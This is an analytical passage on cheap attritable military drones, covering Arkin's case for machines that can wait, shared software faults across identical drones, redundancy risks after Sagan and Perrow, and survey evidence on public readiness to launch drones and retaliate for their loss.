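The same method gives a worse result for mistaken strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that each aircraft or drone has a 1% chance of an unintended engagement. The chance of at least one is then about 10% for the ten aircraft and 26% for the thirty drones. Another drone can attack a tank that the first one missed, but it cannot undo an attack on an ambulance. Keeping the risk at 10% would require each drone to make mistakes only a third as often as each aircraft. Supporters have reason to hope for fewer mistakes because a drone can risk waiting.

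### A machine that can afford to wait

The best-known statement of this idea is in a paper by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists six reasons why robots may one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and the first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who hesitates over an unclear target may die, and so has a reason to fire early, whereas a robot that its commander can sacrifice can hold fire until the identification is more certain.

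In a simple model, an approaching vehicle is hostile with probability *p*. Firing at once causes harm *M*, a mistaken strike, if the vehicle is not hostile, and waiting allows harm *L* if it is. Firing at once has the lower expected harm only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or *p* is greater than *M* / (*L* + *M*). If a helicopter crew considers its own loss as bad as a mistaken strike, it should fire once it is more than 50% sure the vehicle is hostile. If waiting risks only a cheap drone, and losing it is a tenth as bad as a mistaken strike, the threshold rises to 91%.

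Arkin bases his argument on the absence of a crew, not on price, but it extends to cheap drones. A commander may want to protect a $20 million uncrewed aircraft almost as much as a crewed one, but has much less reason to fire early to save a $35,000 drone.

Spare drones also make it easier to wait. If only two aircraft are over the river, a vehicle that gets past one of them may escape for good. An operator with thirty drones can let a doubtful vehicle pass and have another drone look at it from a different angle farther down the road. The spare then provides slack for stopping a mistaken strike as well as for completing the mission, provided that an operator is free to direct it. This is the best reason to believe that extra drones reduce hurry.

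The drone's price is only part of *L*, however. If the vehicle may be about to fire on friendly troops on the near bank, waiting endangers those troops however cheap the drone is. Arkin's argument is strongest when a delay puts only the drone at risk, as with a scout far ahead of its own side. It is weakest in close fighting, where soldiers are most likely to call for a drone in a hurry.

Arkin supports his case with a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged Iraqi property. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. These findings suggest that machines without anger might behave better, but they do not show that fear for one's own life caused the misconduct. Arkin's example of the USS *Vincennes*, an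 American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is more relevant to that fear. He uses it to show how people under stress force new information into a pattern they already expect. The crew also believed that the aircraft was attacking their ship, which gave them a reason to fire before they were sure.

Arkin doesn't claim that such robots exist. The "daunting problems" he lists include developing software that can tell fighters from civilians and finding a clear way to assign responsibility. In a later article, Arkin (2015) limits his proposal to narrow missions such as guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and in places with few civilians, with soldiers alongside and a human override. He also extends the argument about waiting, saying that a machine could accept much more risk than a soldier to find out whether someone is hostile, for instance by moving closer.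 He supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until researchers could show that the benefits were achievable.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that machines just need more time. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he points out that a weapon that hunts armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while both the sensor and the scene are moving. Even perfect vision would not be enough, because in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A drone could circle the playground for ten minutes, take clear pictures of the tank, and still not recognise that it is harmless. In the model above, waiting helps only if it brings *p* closer to the truth.

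Machine vision has improved greatly since 2016, which weakens the objection about umbrellas more than the one about playgrounds. Sparrow accepts that identification becomes much easier in restricted settings, so he and Arkin are closer on this point than they first appear. They still disagree about whether doing better than human soldiers is enough. Sparrow considers that standard controversial because it judges weapons by their results alone, and he supports a ban on other grounds.

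Commanders could also use a drone's lack of fear to keep attacking rather than to be patient. According to an article from the National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2017), enemy fire would not stop a robot swarm from advancing, because the robots do not care about casualties. Arkin, too, includes "faster target engagement" among the military benefits of autonomy. A small battery-powered drone also cannot circle for long. If the battery runs low while the target is still unclear, the operator has to choose between an uncertain strike and wasting the drone, unless orders already require breaking off when in doubt.

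### Spares that nobody planned

Spare drones are buffers designed into the system, and Perrow lists designed-in buffers as a feature of tight coupling. This classification has a practical basis, though it can seem unfair to a planner who has bought extra drones.

With thirty drones at the river, the commander can replace those that crash or are shot down. But if fog blinds their cameras, the spares are useless too. An engineer on the bank who can hear tank engines is then more useful than another ten drones. A force is loosely coupled in Perrow's full sense when it has many people and machines that happen to be useful for something other than their official purpose.

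Scharre offers two examples that come close to this. Maintainers could take parts from broken drones to repair others. The US Army also owned thousands of working Humvees and M113 armoured carriers that it would not use in future wars because their armour was too thin to protect a crew. Although the Army had not bought them for this purpose, kits costing tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle could turn them into robots, for which thin armour matters less.

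DARPA planned to design for improvisation. Its engineers wanted to build "any needed connections" between systems at short notice, rather than rely on a single fixed standard, so that commanders could combine units in ways nobody had foreseen. This is a reasonable answer to Perrow, since people can plan to be flexible without planning each substitution. But nobody would have time to test a connection that engineers wrote during a battle.

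Extra parts can even do harm. Political scientist Scott Sagan studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, and Perrow's entry *Accidents, Normal* reports his view that redundancy may cause more trouble than it prevents. Thirty drones over one crossing compete for the same radio frequencies, and each could collide with any of the other 29.

In a chart in the entry, Perrow also places "military adventures" near universities, among complex but loosely coupled systems, and military early warning near nuclear plants, among complex and tightly coupled ones. This raises a doubt about the argument's starting point, since on this view an army in the field already has many ways to improvise, and spare drones add to slack that it partly has. Connecting every sensor to every weapon for an instant response could make the army more tightly coupled, as early warning is.

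Slack also makes a system less efficient. Perrow mentions Canadian nuclear reactors that engineers reportedly consider safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. A force that expects heavy losses relies on a warehouse of unused drones and a factory running at half capacity, both of which look like waste in peacetime.

### Replacement as slack

Thirty drones over the river provide slack for one battle, but in a long war slack depends on how fast factories replace losses. Giordano and Bitterman's cost table in Small Wars Journal shows how quickly the total cost grows at $35,000 a drone. The last column below adds a comparison with the roughly 90,000 drones that the Pentagon had ordered or planned to buy under the Drone Dominance Program by mid-2026. Those drones have a shorter range than the one in the table, so the column compares only quantities.

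| Drones used per month | Production cost per month | How long 90,000 drones would last |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $350 million | 9 months |
| 40,000 | $1.4 billion | 2¼ months |
| 80,000 | $2.8 billion | 34 days |
| 200,000 | $7 billion | 14 days |

The lowest rate is realistic. Giordano and Bitterman, citing the Hudson Institute, write that Ukraine routinely uses more than 10,000 small drones a month in heavy fighting. They expect a war with a power like China to consume tens or hundreds of thousands. At 10,000 a month, the United States can bear the cost of $350 million, which they equate with between a third and half of the missiles aboard one destroyer. At 200,000 a month, they think it would have to start mobilising its industry.

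Producing drones takes materials and parts as well as money, however. Giordano and Bitterman warn that a cheap drone may depend on scarce materials, specialised computer chips or a supplier with a small output. If one factory makes the motor for every model, a fire there stops all the replacements. Hicks and Sherman recall that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and made many of their components. They write that this left the United States "tip-toeing around a Chinese-dominated supply chain" for equipment that its forces needed.

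Laird objected at the end of 2023 that Replicator had no credible manufacturing plan, after decades in which a few large companies had come to control American arms production. By 2026 the Pentagon had partly met this objection, since it was buying tens of thousands of drones and reported less dependence on foreign suppliers. Laird also noted that much of the industry able to build such drones lies outside the defence sector. That could be an advantage in Perrow's terms, because a civilian electronics plant that switches to drones is a substitute that no military planner had to fund in advance. Hicks made a similar point in her speech when she said troops could have drones produced "closer to the tactical edge", meaning near the fighting.

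But faster production can lower quality. Perrow notes that production pressure increases the chance of small failures. If a factory triples its output and more of its drones fail in flight, each drone's chance of success falls below 50%, and the commander needs more drones for the same result.

When replacements stop, each remaining drone becomes much more valuable. In the earlier example, thirty drones had a 98% chance of achieving ten successes. With 25 left, the chance is 89%, and with 20 it is 59%. Losing one drone out of thirty lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, but losing one out of twenty lowers it by almost nine.

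Scarcity should make the commander slower to launch, and critics fear that cheap drones remove this hesitation. But scarcity also gives the commander more reason not to wait. Sending a drone down for a closer look at a doubtful vehicle exposes the drone to enemy fire, and losing one matters more when only twenty are left.

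## Faults that affect many drones at once

Spare drones help the commander at the river only if the drones fail separately, but the thirty drones are copies of each other. They run the same program, probably take their position from the same satellites, and may all have received the same update the night before. A fault in any of these can ground the whole force, including the spares. A fault in the target-recognition software is more dangerous, because a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank keeps flying and attacks it, and the spares have the same fault.

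### The same fault in three weapons

The harm such a mistake does depends on the weapon. In his 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre compares three weapons with the same fault. Suppose all three hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and software, and the software begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The first weapon is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar a person has chosen. The second is the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The third is an armed drone, still hypothetical when Scharre wrote, that selects its own targets, fires missiles at them and returns home.

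| | HARM missile | Harpy loitering munition | Autonomous armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | The surroundings of one radar | A wide area | Potentially thousands of miles |
| Time aloft | About 4½ minutes | More than 2½ hours | 8 to 24 hours, depending on the design |
| Shots | One | One | Several |
| What a person decides | To attack a particular radar | To attack any radar in the area | To send the drone out |
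| Wrong targets in one flight | At most one | At most one | As many as the drone has missiles |

A HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is in its sensor's view during the short time the sensor is on. A Harpy has more than thirty times as long to find a wrong target. Both weapons destroy themselves when they strike, so an operator who sees the first strike go wrong can stop launching, although Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. The autonomous drone can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles. But Scharre estimates that if the drone has to send a person a picture of each target and wait for approval, its damage potential is about the same as the HARM's, even though it still searches a wide area for hours.

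The person who fires a HARM also knows more at launch than the operator of a Harpy, such as whether the chosen radar is in a town. The Harpy operator can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

A cheap one-way drone that a pilot steers by camera into a chosen truck is close to a HARM, while one that looks for trucks by itself is a kind of Harpy. Either way, the single warhead limits the damage. Scharre worries that an autonomous armed drone patrolling during a crisis could attack a legitimate enemy target before any person had decided to start fighting. One-way drones have an advantage here over armed drones that return, because launching one is already a decision to use force, so nobody sends it on a routine patrol.

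A low price weakens the limit of one warhead per drone, because the commander can afford thirty drones. It does not shorten the search, make recall possible or improve the software. Scharre wants armed forces to add up the damage that all their autonomous weapons of one type could do if they failed together, and by that measure thirty Harpies carry as many shots as ten drones with three missiles each. Separate launches help only if someone sees the result of one before ordering the next. If all thirty drones take off within a minute, the launches are in practice a single decision.

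### Thirty small risks or one large one

Suppose again that each of the thirty drones has a 1% chance of striking the wrong target. That figure can describe drones that make their own separate mistakes. It can also describe drones that nearly always work but share a fault which, on one mission in a hundred, sends all of them to wrong targets. The average is the same in both cases, 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 wrong strikes per mission, but the risks are very different:

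| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong strikes per mission | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one | 26% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 4 trillion | 1% |
| Chance of thirty | Practically zero | 1% |

The figure for ten or more independent errors comes from adding up the chances of every result from ten to thirty:

P(at least 10 wrong strikes) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, for k from 10 to 30

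The force with the shared fault usually looks safer. It completes 99 missions in 100 without a wrong strike, compared with 74 for the force with independent errors. This makes the shared fault hard to find in testing. In fifty realistic test missions, independent errors will almost certainly appear, but there is about a 60% chance that the shared fault will not. The testers would then approve the drones because they had seen no wrong strikes.

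Thirty wrong strikes is the worst case, in which every drone finds something to attack and nobody intervenes. If the commander sends five drones at a time and checks the results before sending more, the same fault causes at most five wrong strikes, and the average falls from 0.3 to 0.05. This works only if the check can reveal the error, and a distant fireball looks much the same whether the vehicle was a tank or a tractor.

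Scharre argues that human forces have a natural protection against such faults. People in the same situation reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. This seems right for judgements such as identifying a blurred shape, but less so for mistakes passed down the chain of command, since a wrong map or a bad order can mislead every crew at once. Even then, some crews may notice a playground at the site marked as a headquarters, whereas identical drones would either all notice it or all miss it.

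### What thirty drones have in common

Recognition software is the most direct source of shared errors. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that people see as static or wavy lines. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but drones that run the same software still share its remaining weaknesses. An enemy who discovers a painted pattern that makes one drone miss a tank, or detect one where there is none, can use it against all of them. A force that ran several different programs would be less exposed.

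Ordinary code has hidden faults too. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines in some cases, which still leaves 100 to 500 in a program of a million lines. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The F-22s were among the most expensive aircraft in the world, so common-mode failure is not limited to cheap equipment. Low prices matter because they let a force own thousands of copies of the same drone, all of which could share a fault.

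Light shows, where one operator flies hundreds of small identical drones, are a civilian example of how files and settings can affect a fleet. On 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and descended rapidly during a show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. DroneXL (2025) reports that investigators found that several of the 500 drones had not received a file with their flight path, and that the whole show was seven degrees out of alignment. A drone flying to a point ten kilometres away with a seven-degree error in direction would arrive about 1.2 kilometres to one side. At the river, that could put it at a village instead of the crossing. An enemy can try to cause a similar error by spoofing, or sending false signals that a drone accepts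 as real.

Data links can also fail for a whole fleet. Reuters found from internal documents that a worldwide outage of Starlink, the satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour in August 2025 (Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, 2026). Spare boats did not help because they used the same link. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry the data for several vehicles at once, so adding drones can weaken the link they all need. Bryan Clark, who criticised Replicator's focus on numbers, told Reuters that the benefits of such a widely available service justify accepting its weaknesses.

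Clark's answer is reasonable for the mission, but whether it is reasonable for preventing mistaken strikes depends on what a drone does when it loses contact. The boats stopped, which spoiled the test but endangered nobody. If they had been attack drones instructed to continue, the same outage would have left every operator unable to abort for an hour.

A fault in shared control software can also affect many drones at once. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report about a Navy exercise in which drone boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats failed, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately.

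Buying from several makers removes some of these dependencies but can create new interactions. In a Navy test in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a rival company's boat hit it and vaulted over its deck (The Japan Times, 2025, describing videos of the collision). The first failure could damage the second boat without the two sharing a fault. None of these incidents involved a weapon striking the wrong target. They are good evidence that shared faults and unplanned interactions occur in real fleets, but they don't show how often such faults would lead to mistaken attacks.

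### Many separate drones or one coordinated group

Thirty drones can also share an error because of how they make decisions. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 small drones, reportedly with a separate pilot for each, so a pilot who misread the scene would have misdirected only one drone. As software takes over the coordination, one misreading can misdirect many drones, depending on how the group combines what its members detect. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes three ways of combining this information in *Whose Decision Was It?*, a July 2026 essay published by the Lieber Institute.

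A small group of drones can be set to attack only when each drone's own threshold for identifying a target has been met. If three drones observe the same ambulance and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle, the chance that all three do so is one in a million. But if each drone independently recognises a real tank 90% of the time, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time. The rule gives the commander more slack to stop a mistaken strike but lowers the chance of completing the mission. If the drones share a recognition fault, that slack disappears because they will all misidentify the ambulance.

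A large operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets, and planners accept losing the rest. If each drone acts on what it detects itself, its errors stay separate from those of the other drones. Oktenli worries that responsibility spreads across the group and that nobody can tell from any one drone's conduct whether the attack was lawful. A commander who counts only successful hits also has no reason to check whether a drone struck an ambulance.

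When one drone leads and the rest follow, anyone who misleads the leader misleads them all. In the calculation above, the leader's ordinary 1% chance of error becomes a 1% chance of thirty wrong strikes. This can happen without a software bug, because the followers share the leader's error rather than erring independently.

Oktenli focuses mainly on who is accountable, and he points out that designers choose the arrangement long before a commander launches anything. He recommends records that nobody can alter, but explains that an enemy could defeat them by feeding a group of drones slightly false information for weeks. This could distort the drones' shared picture of the battlefield while every record remained consistent with the others.

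Some engineers would not call any of these groups a swarm. Bates and Quick wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (August 2025) that they had seen no true drone swarm anywhere, after interviewing at least a hundred specialists. They define a swarm as drones that keep a shared picture up to date and decide jointly what to do, without a leader or central controller. That excludes light shows, leader-and-follower groups and a hundred drones controlled by one person. Bates runs a company that licenses software for such joint decisions, which gives her a commercial reason to find existing products inadequate.

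Bates and Quick's claim is now more than a year old. In July 2026 Oktenli wrote that Ukraine was moving towards more coordination by software, and that analysts often describe Russia's long-range strikes as following a leader. Neither example meets their definition, so his account does not refute their claim, though it cannot rule out a secret system.

A true swarm would remove the leader as a single point of failure, but its members would still need to agree, "continuously and reliably", on what Bates and Quick call a shared picture of the world. If that picture labels tractors as tanks, all the drones will make the same mistake. Bates and Quick also expect a swarm to assign one drone to each target, which saves ammunition and reduces unintended damage. When the targets are wrong, this efficiency does more harm, because a swarm would send thirty drones to thirty different tractors, while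 uncoordinated drones might all hit the same few.

### When spares add risk

The spares discussed so far fail to help, but redundancy could also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites, in response to demands after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways this could happen, and Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates them with examples from other fields.

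Redundancy can fail in three ways. The first is common-mode error, where one event disables all the backups. The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but one accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three. The second is shirking, where each person checks less carefully because others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Drone testers and operators can shirk in the same way. The third is overcompensation, where people use the extra safety to take extra risks. A commander with plenty of spare drones may send them out in fog that would have kept two costly aircraft on the ground.

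Extra parts can raise the total risk when each part can cause a disaster by itself. Ghaffarzadegan explains this in *How a System Backfires* using aircraft engines. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 1 in 1,000. A second engine cuts it to about 1 in 48,000. A third and fourth barely reduce the already tiny risk of having no working engine, but each adds another chance of fire, so with four engines the total is about 1 in 25,000. Similarly, the thirtieth drone at the river could lower or raise the total risk, depending on how many drones the mission needs and how often each one attacks the wrong thing.

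Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode error, in the form of guards who secretly work for the attackers, was enough to make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made that effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause a fall by itself but left the site more exposed to a common-mode error. The results rest on assumed relationships because real data were lacking. The assumption that the number of guards grew while the capacity to supervise them stayed the same is especially relevant to drones.

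Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that nobody knew how strong the effects Sagan described were. In Sagan's example of shirking, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, adding guards soon makes the force almost fully effective. Bunn added that a traitor is a serious problem among five guards but makes little difference among twenty, and that a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task.

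Bunn's reply partly applies to drones. With thirty drones, the commander can insist on a second look from another angle, and one defective drone matters less than it would among five. But when all the drones share a software fault, they are like a force in which every guard is a turncoat, and adding more drones does not help.

Spares can also hide a fault, because the force keeps working despite it. Suppose the commander loses an average of three drones a day to enemy fire, and a new software fault brings down one more each day. After ten days, the total will be around forty instead of thirty. Chance alone often moves a ten-day total by five or six, so the extra losses may only just have begun to look suspicious. The crash of a $20 million aircraft would have prompted an investigation on the first day.

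### Can good organisations prevent these failures?

High-reliability theory is a well-known rival to Perrow's view that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants that had fewer accidents than their dangerous work would suggest. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reproduces Sagan's comparison of the two schools. In high-reliability theory, leaders put safety first, people near the equipment have authority to respond to surprises, and crews train constantly and learn from their errors. The theory also favours redundancy to make "a reliable system out of unreliable parts". The same principle underlies the calculation in which thirty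 unreliable drones outperform ten good aircraft.

Cheap drones meet one of these conditions very well, because crews can practise with them, crash them and try again, which no air force would allow with an expensive jet. Other conditions are harder to meet. High-reliability organisations worry constantly about small failures, but a force that treats its drones as consumables has little reason to examine each one that does not come back. Experience is also less useful when the software changes overnight, because an operator who has learned where the old version goes wrong has to start learning again.

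UNIDIR doubts that armed forces can put safety first in battle. A commander may prefer radio silence, which preserves surprise, to a link that would let an operator shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The commander may also not want the drones to be too predictable, because the enemy could exploit that. A carrier's flight-deck crew can stop launching aircraft when something looks wrong, but a drone unit under attack may have to choose between risking a software fault and letting the enemy advance.

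Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces many accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years before the armed forces received a system. He thinks both schools start too late, because they examine how the armed forces run a system after receiving it. Under the waterfall method, a contractor agrees on a specification, then designs the system, then builds it, then tests it. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. In one study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage.

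His clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The system's timing had drifted after long continuous use. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed nobody would run the computer for so long without restarting it. They could have learned otherwise from the soldiers using the system, so the case fits poorly with Perrow's theory, which is about surprising combinations of failures.

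Ding also reinterprets the USS *Vincennes* case, which Arkin used to show how stress distorts judgement. The crew reported that the Iranian airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing it climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, the crew had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during the fight. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the developers in one meeting of a few hours. Ding finds a similar lack of feedback behind the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017. Ten sailors died in that collision, which followed confusion over which touch-screen station was controlling the ship.

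Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The number of flights overwhelmed the program, but within 12 hours the developers, working with its users, had made several fixes. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that an error in a flight schedule has different consequences from an error in a weapon. He also doubts that constant software releases would suit nuclear command systems. His three accidents and one success show how poor feedback can cause harm, but not how often it does, because he does not count the safe systems that contractors built by the waterfall method.

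If Ding is right, cheap drones have an advantage over the weapons in his accident cases. Operators try out the models in the Gauntlets before the Pentagon orders in bulk, and Hegseth wants rapid software updates. The U.S. Navy also reports calls for feedback that lets companies improve their products in real time, alongside an official's summary of its new approach as "Low-cost. Attritable. No regrets." A known fault like the one in 1991 should not last long under such a system.

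Perrow's theory gives a reason for caution, because every update can also introduce a new fault. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that affects all the drones. With one release a year, and no correction until the next, there are 3.65 faulty days a year on average, because one year in a hundred, on average, is faulty throughout. With a release every night, and a correction the following night, the average is the same, but nearly every year has some faulty days. Small overnight changes are probably less risky than a large annual one, which favours nightly releases. But if each fault takes a week to discover, the average under nightly releases rises to about 25 days a year.

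The safety of fast development therefore depends on how quickly a unit learns that a strike was wrong. A crash on take-off is obvious at once, but a one-way drone that hits the wrong vehicle destroys itself and much of the evidence. The last frame of its video may show only the blurred shape that misled the software. If nobody corrects a record that labels an ambulance as a tank, a unit that retrains its models every night on the day's data may spread the error to all thirty drones.

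## Readiness to launch drones and to retaliate for their loss

A software fault can cause harm only when drones are in use, so the risk depends on how readily commanders and governments launch them. An opponent may also shoot down a drone that flies nearby, and its owner must then decide whether to retaliate. Critics of cheap drones focus on the decision to launch, but the best evidence in favor of these drones concerns the decision to retaliate.

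Political scientists have long expected states to use force more often when technology reduces what they stand to lose. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps apply this to drones using moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who know that somebody else will bear the loss. They argue that a government that risks no pilots will accept riskier and less justified strikes because the harm falls on foreigners. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh quotes Peter Singer, who writes about military robots, as expecting restraint to weaken once politicians can avoid the political consequences, particularly at elections, of "the condolence letter" to a dead soldier's family.

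These arguments are mostly about lives, and the case against attritable drones is also about money. A simple rule separates the two. A commander who weighs expected costs would launch an aircraft when

*B* > *q*(*H* + *D*)

where *B* is the value of the mission, *q* the chance of losing the aircraft, *H* the harm of losing its crew and *D* its price. Taking the crew out reduces *H* to zero, whatever the aircraft costs. Making it cheap then reduces *D*. If the chance of loss is 50%, a $20 million uncrewed aircraft carries an expected loss of $10 million per flight, and a $35,000 drone only $17,500. Any mission worth more than the second figure and less than the first makes sense only with the cheap drone. No commander puts a dollar value on an hour's watch over a river, but the rule shows what a study has to vary. Most of the research compares a drone with a crewed aircraft or with ground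 troops, so it is mainly about *H*.

### Sending a drone or sending a crew

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined both decisions in 2016 with a survey about an imaginary territorial dispute. It questioned 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 656 people it classed as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces. At random, half of the respondents read about drones and half about crewed military aircraft, in otherwise identical words. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* sets out the questions, which were in substance:

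1. Do you approve of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, given a 50% chance that the other side will shoot them down?
2. Do you approve of shooting down the other country's aircraft there?
3. If the other country has shot down one of yours, do you approve of shooting down the next military plane it sends, crewed or not?

The published figures conflict. The CNAS text gives one set for the American public. AFCEA's news summary of the release, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, gives another set without specifying the group.

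| Approve of | Drone (CNAS) | Crewed (CNAS) | Drone (AFCEA) | Crewed (AFCEA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft | Almost 52% | About 42% | Almost 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliating for a loss | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

Both sets of figures show gaps in the same direction on every question, and they nearly match on retaliation. On sending the aircraft, the gap is 10 points in CNAS's figures and 32 in the summary's. The larger one is probably right. CNAS describes the gap on shooting down as "much smaller" than the gap on sending, which fits the summary's figure of 13 points for shooting down but not CNAS's own figure of 27. CNAS also calls the differences statistically significant, but a 10-point gap would not be significant with about 130 Americans in each half.

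All three groups were readier to send a drone than a crew. The Indian respondents differed on the other two questions, as they were only a little readier to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and only a little less ready to retaliate for the loss of a drone. Both differences were small enough to be chance. The Indian respondents were also much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone. CNAS suggests that decades of clashes over Kashmir have made such exchanges seem normal. American restraint over a lost drone may therefore be a poor guide to how another country would react. Across the survey, respondents who had served in the military were more likely than others to favour escalation when the loss was only a drone.

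The 50% risk in the first question put the crew in serious danger. When the danger is lower, having a crew aboard seems to make little difference to American opinion. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran a series of survey experiments about attacks on militants and other weaker opponents. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults played the secretary of defense and chose between pairs of attack plans. The plans varied at random in six features, including the weapon, the objective and the risk to civilians. Participants preferred drone strikes to ground troops. They did not clearly prefer drone strikes to missiles from an aircraft with two officers aboard, even though they thought the officers were in more danger than a drone's pilot.

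In a second experiment, Walsh and Schulzke showed a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen to another 1,000 representative adults and to 1,202 people on Mechanical Turk. Drones again drew more support than ground troops but no more than crewed aircraft. Among the representative adults, the odds of the strongest support were 28% lower for ground troops than for drones. According to the story, the militants probably had no weapons that could hit an aeroplane, so the crewed aircraft was almost as safe as the drone. This helps reconcile the result with the CNAS survey, but it cannot explain the first experiment, in which nobody told respondents that the crew was safe.

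Walsh and Schulzke also tested moral hazard directly. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half were told that alternatives to American intervention, such as airlifting in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and half that they probably would not. Good alternatives made people 10 to 20% less likely to support the attack, and the reduction was about the same for drones as for the other two methods. If drones made people careless, the alternatives should have made no difference to those who read about drones.

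Even the preference for drones over soldiers may be weaker than it looked. Walsh suspected that the earlier effect was too large and returned to the question in McDonald and Walsh (2020), *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*. Leaders may choose drones for the conflicts in which ground forces would suffer most, so a person who reads about a drone strike may also imagine a more dangerous war. In the paper's three new experiments, support for drone strikes and for ground troops did not differ.

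Singer's claim about voters therefore has modest support at best. But voters do not decide when to launch drones, and the evidence on the people who do is less clear. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, used the wording of Presidents Bush and Obama's statements to estimate how much risk each would accept. They summarise the result in *How Will Trump Wage War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance. Obama, the more cautious of the two, relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama. In this account, drones appealed to a president because he disliked risk, which is what critics fear, but it leaves open how many of those strikes crewed aircraft would otherwise have carried out. A participant in Washington's policy debates, writing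 for CNAS (2018), recalled that some of the appeal was that drones "offered options where previously there were none".

Rules about who could be targeted also affected the number of drone strikes. As Walsh and Schulzke recount, the United States at first attacked only named militant leaders in Pakistan, and launched four drone strikes there in 2007. In early 2008 it began to allow attacks on groups of armed men who merely behaved like militants, and by 2010 it was launching about 120 strikes a year. The increase came just after a change in the targeting rules, not in the price of drones.

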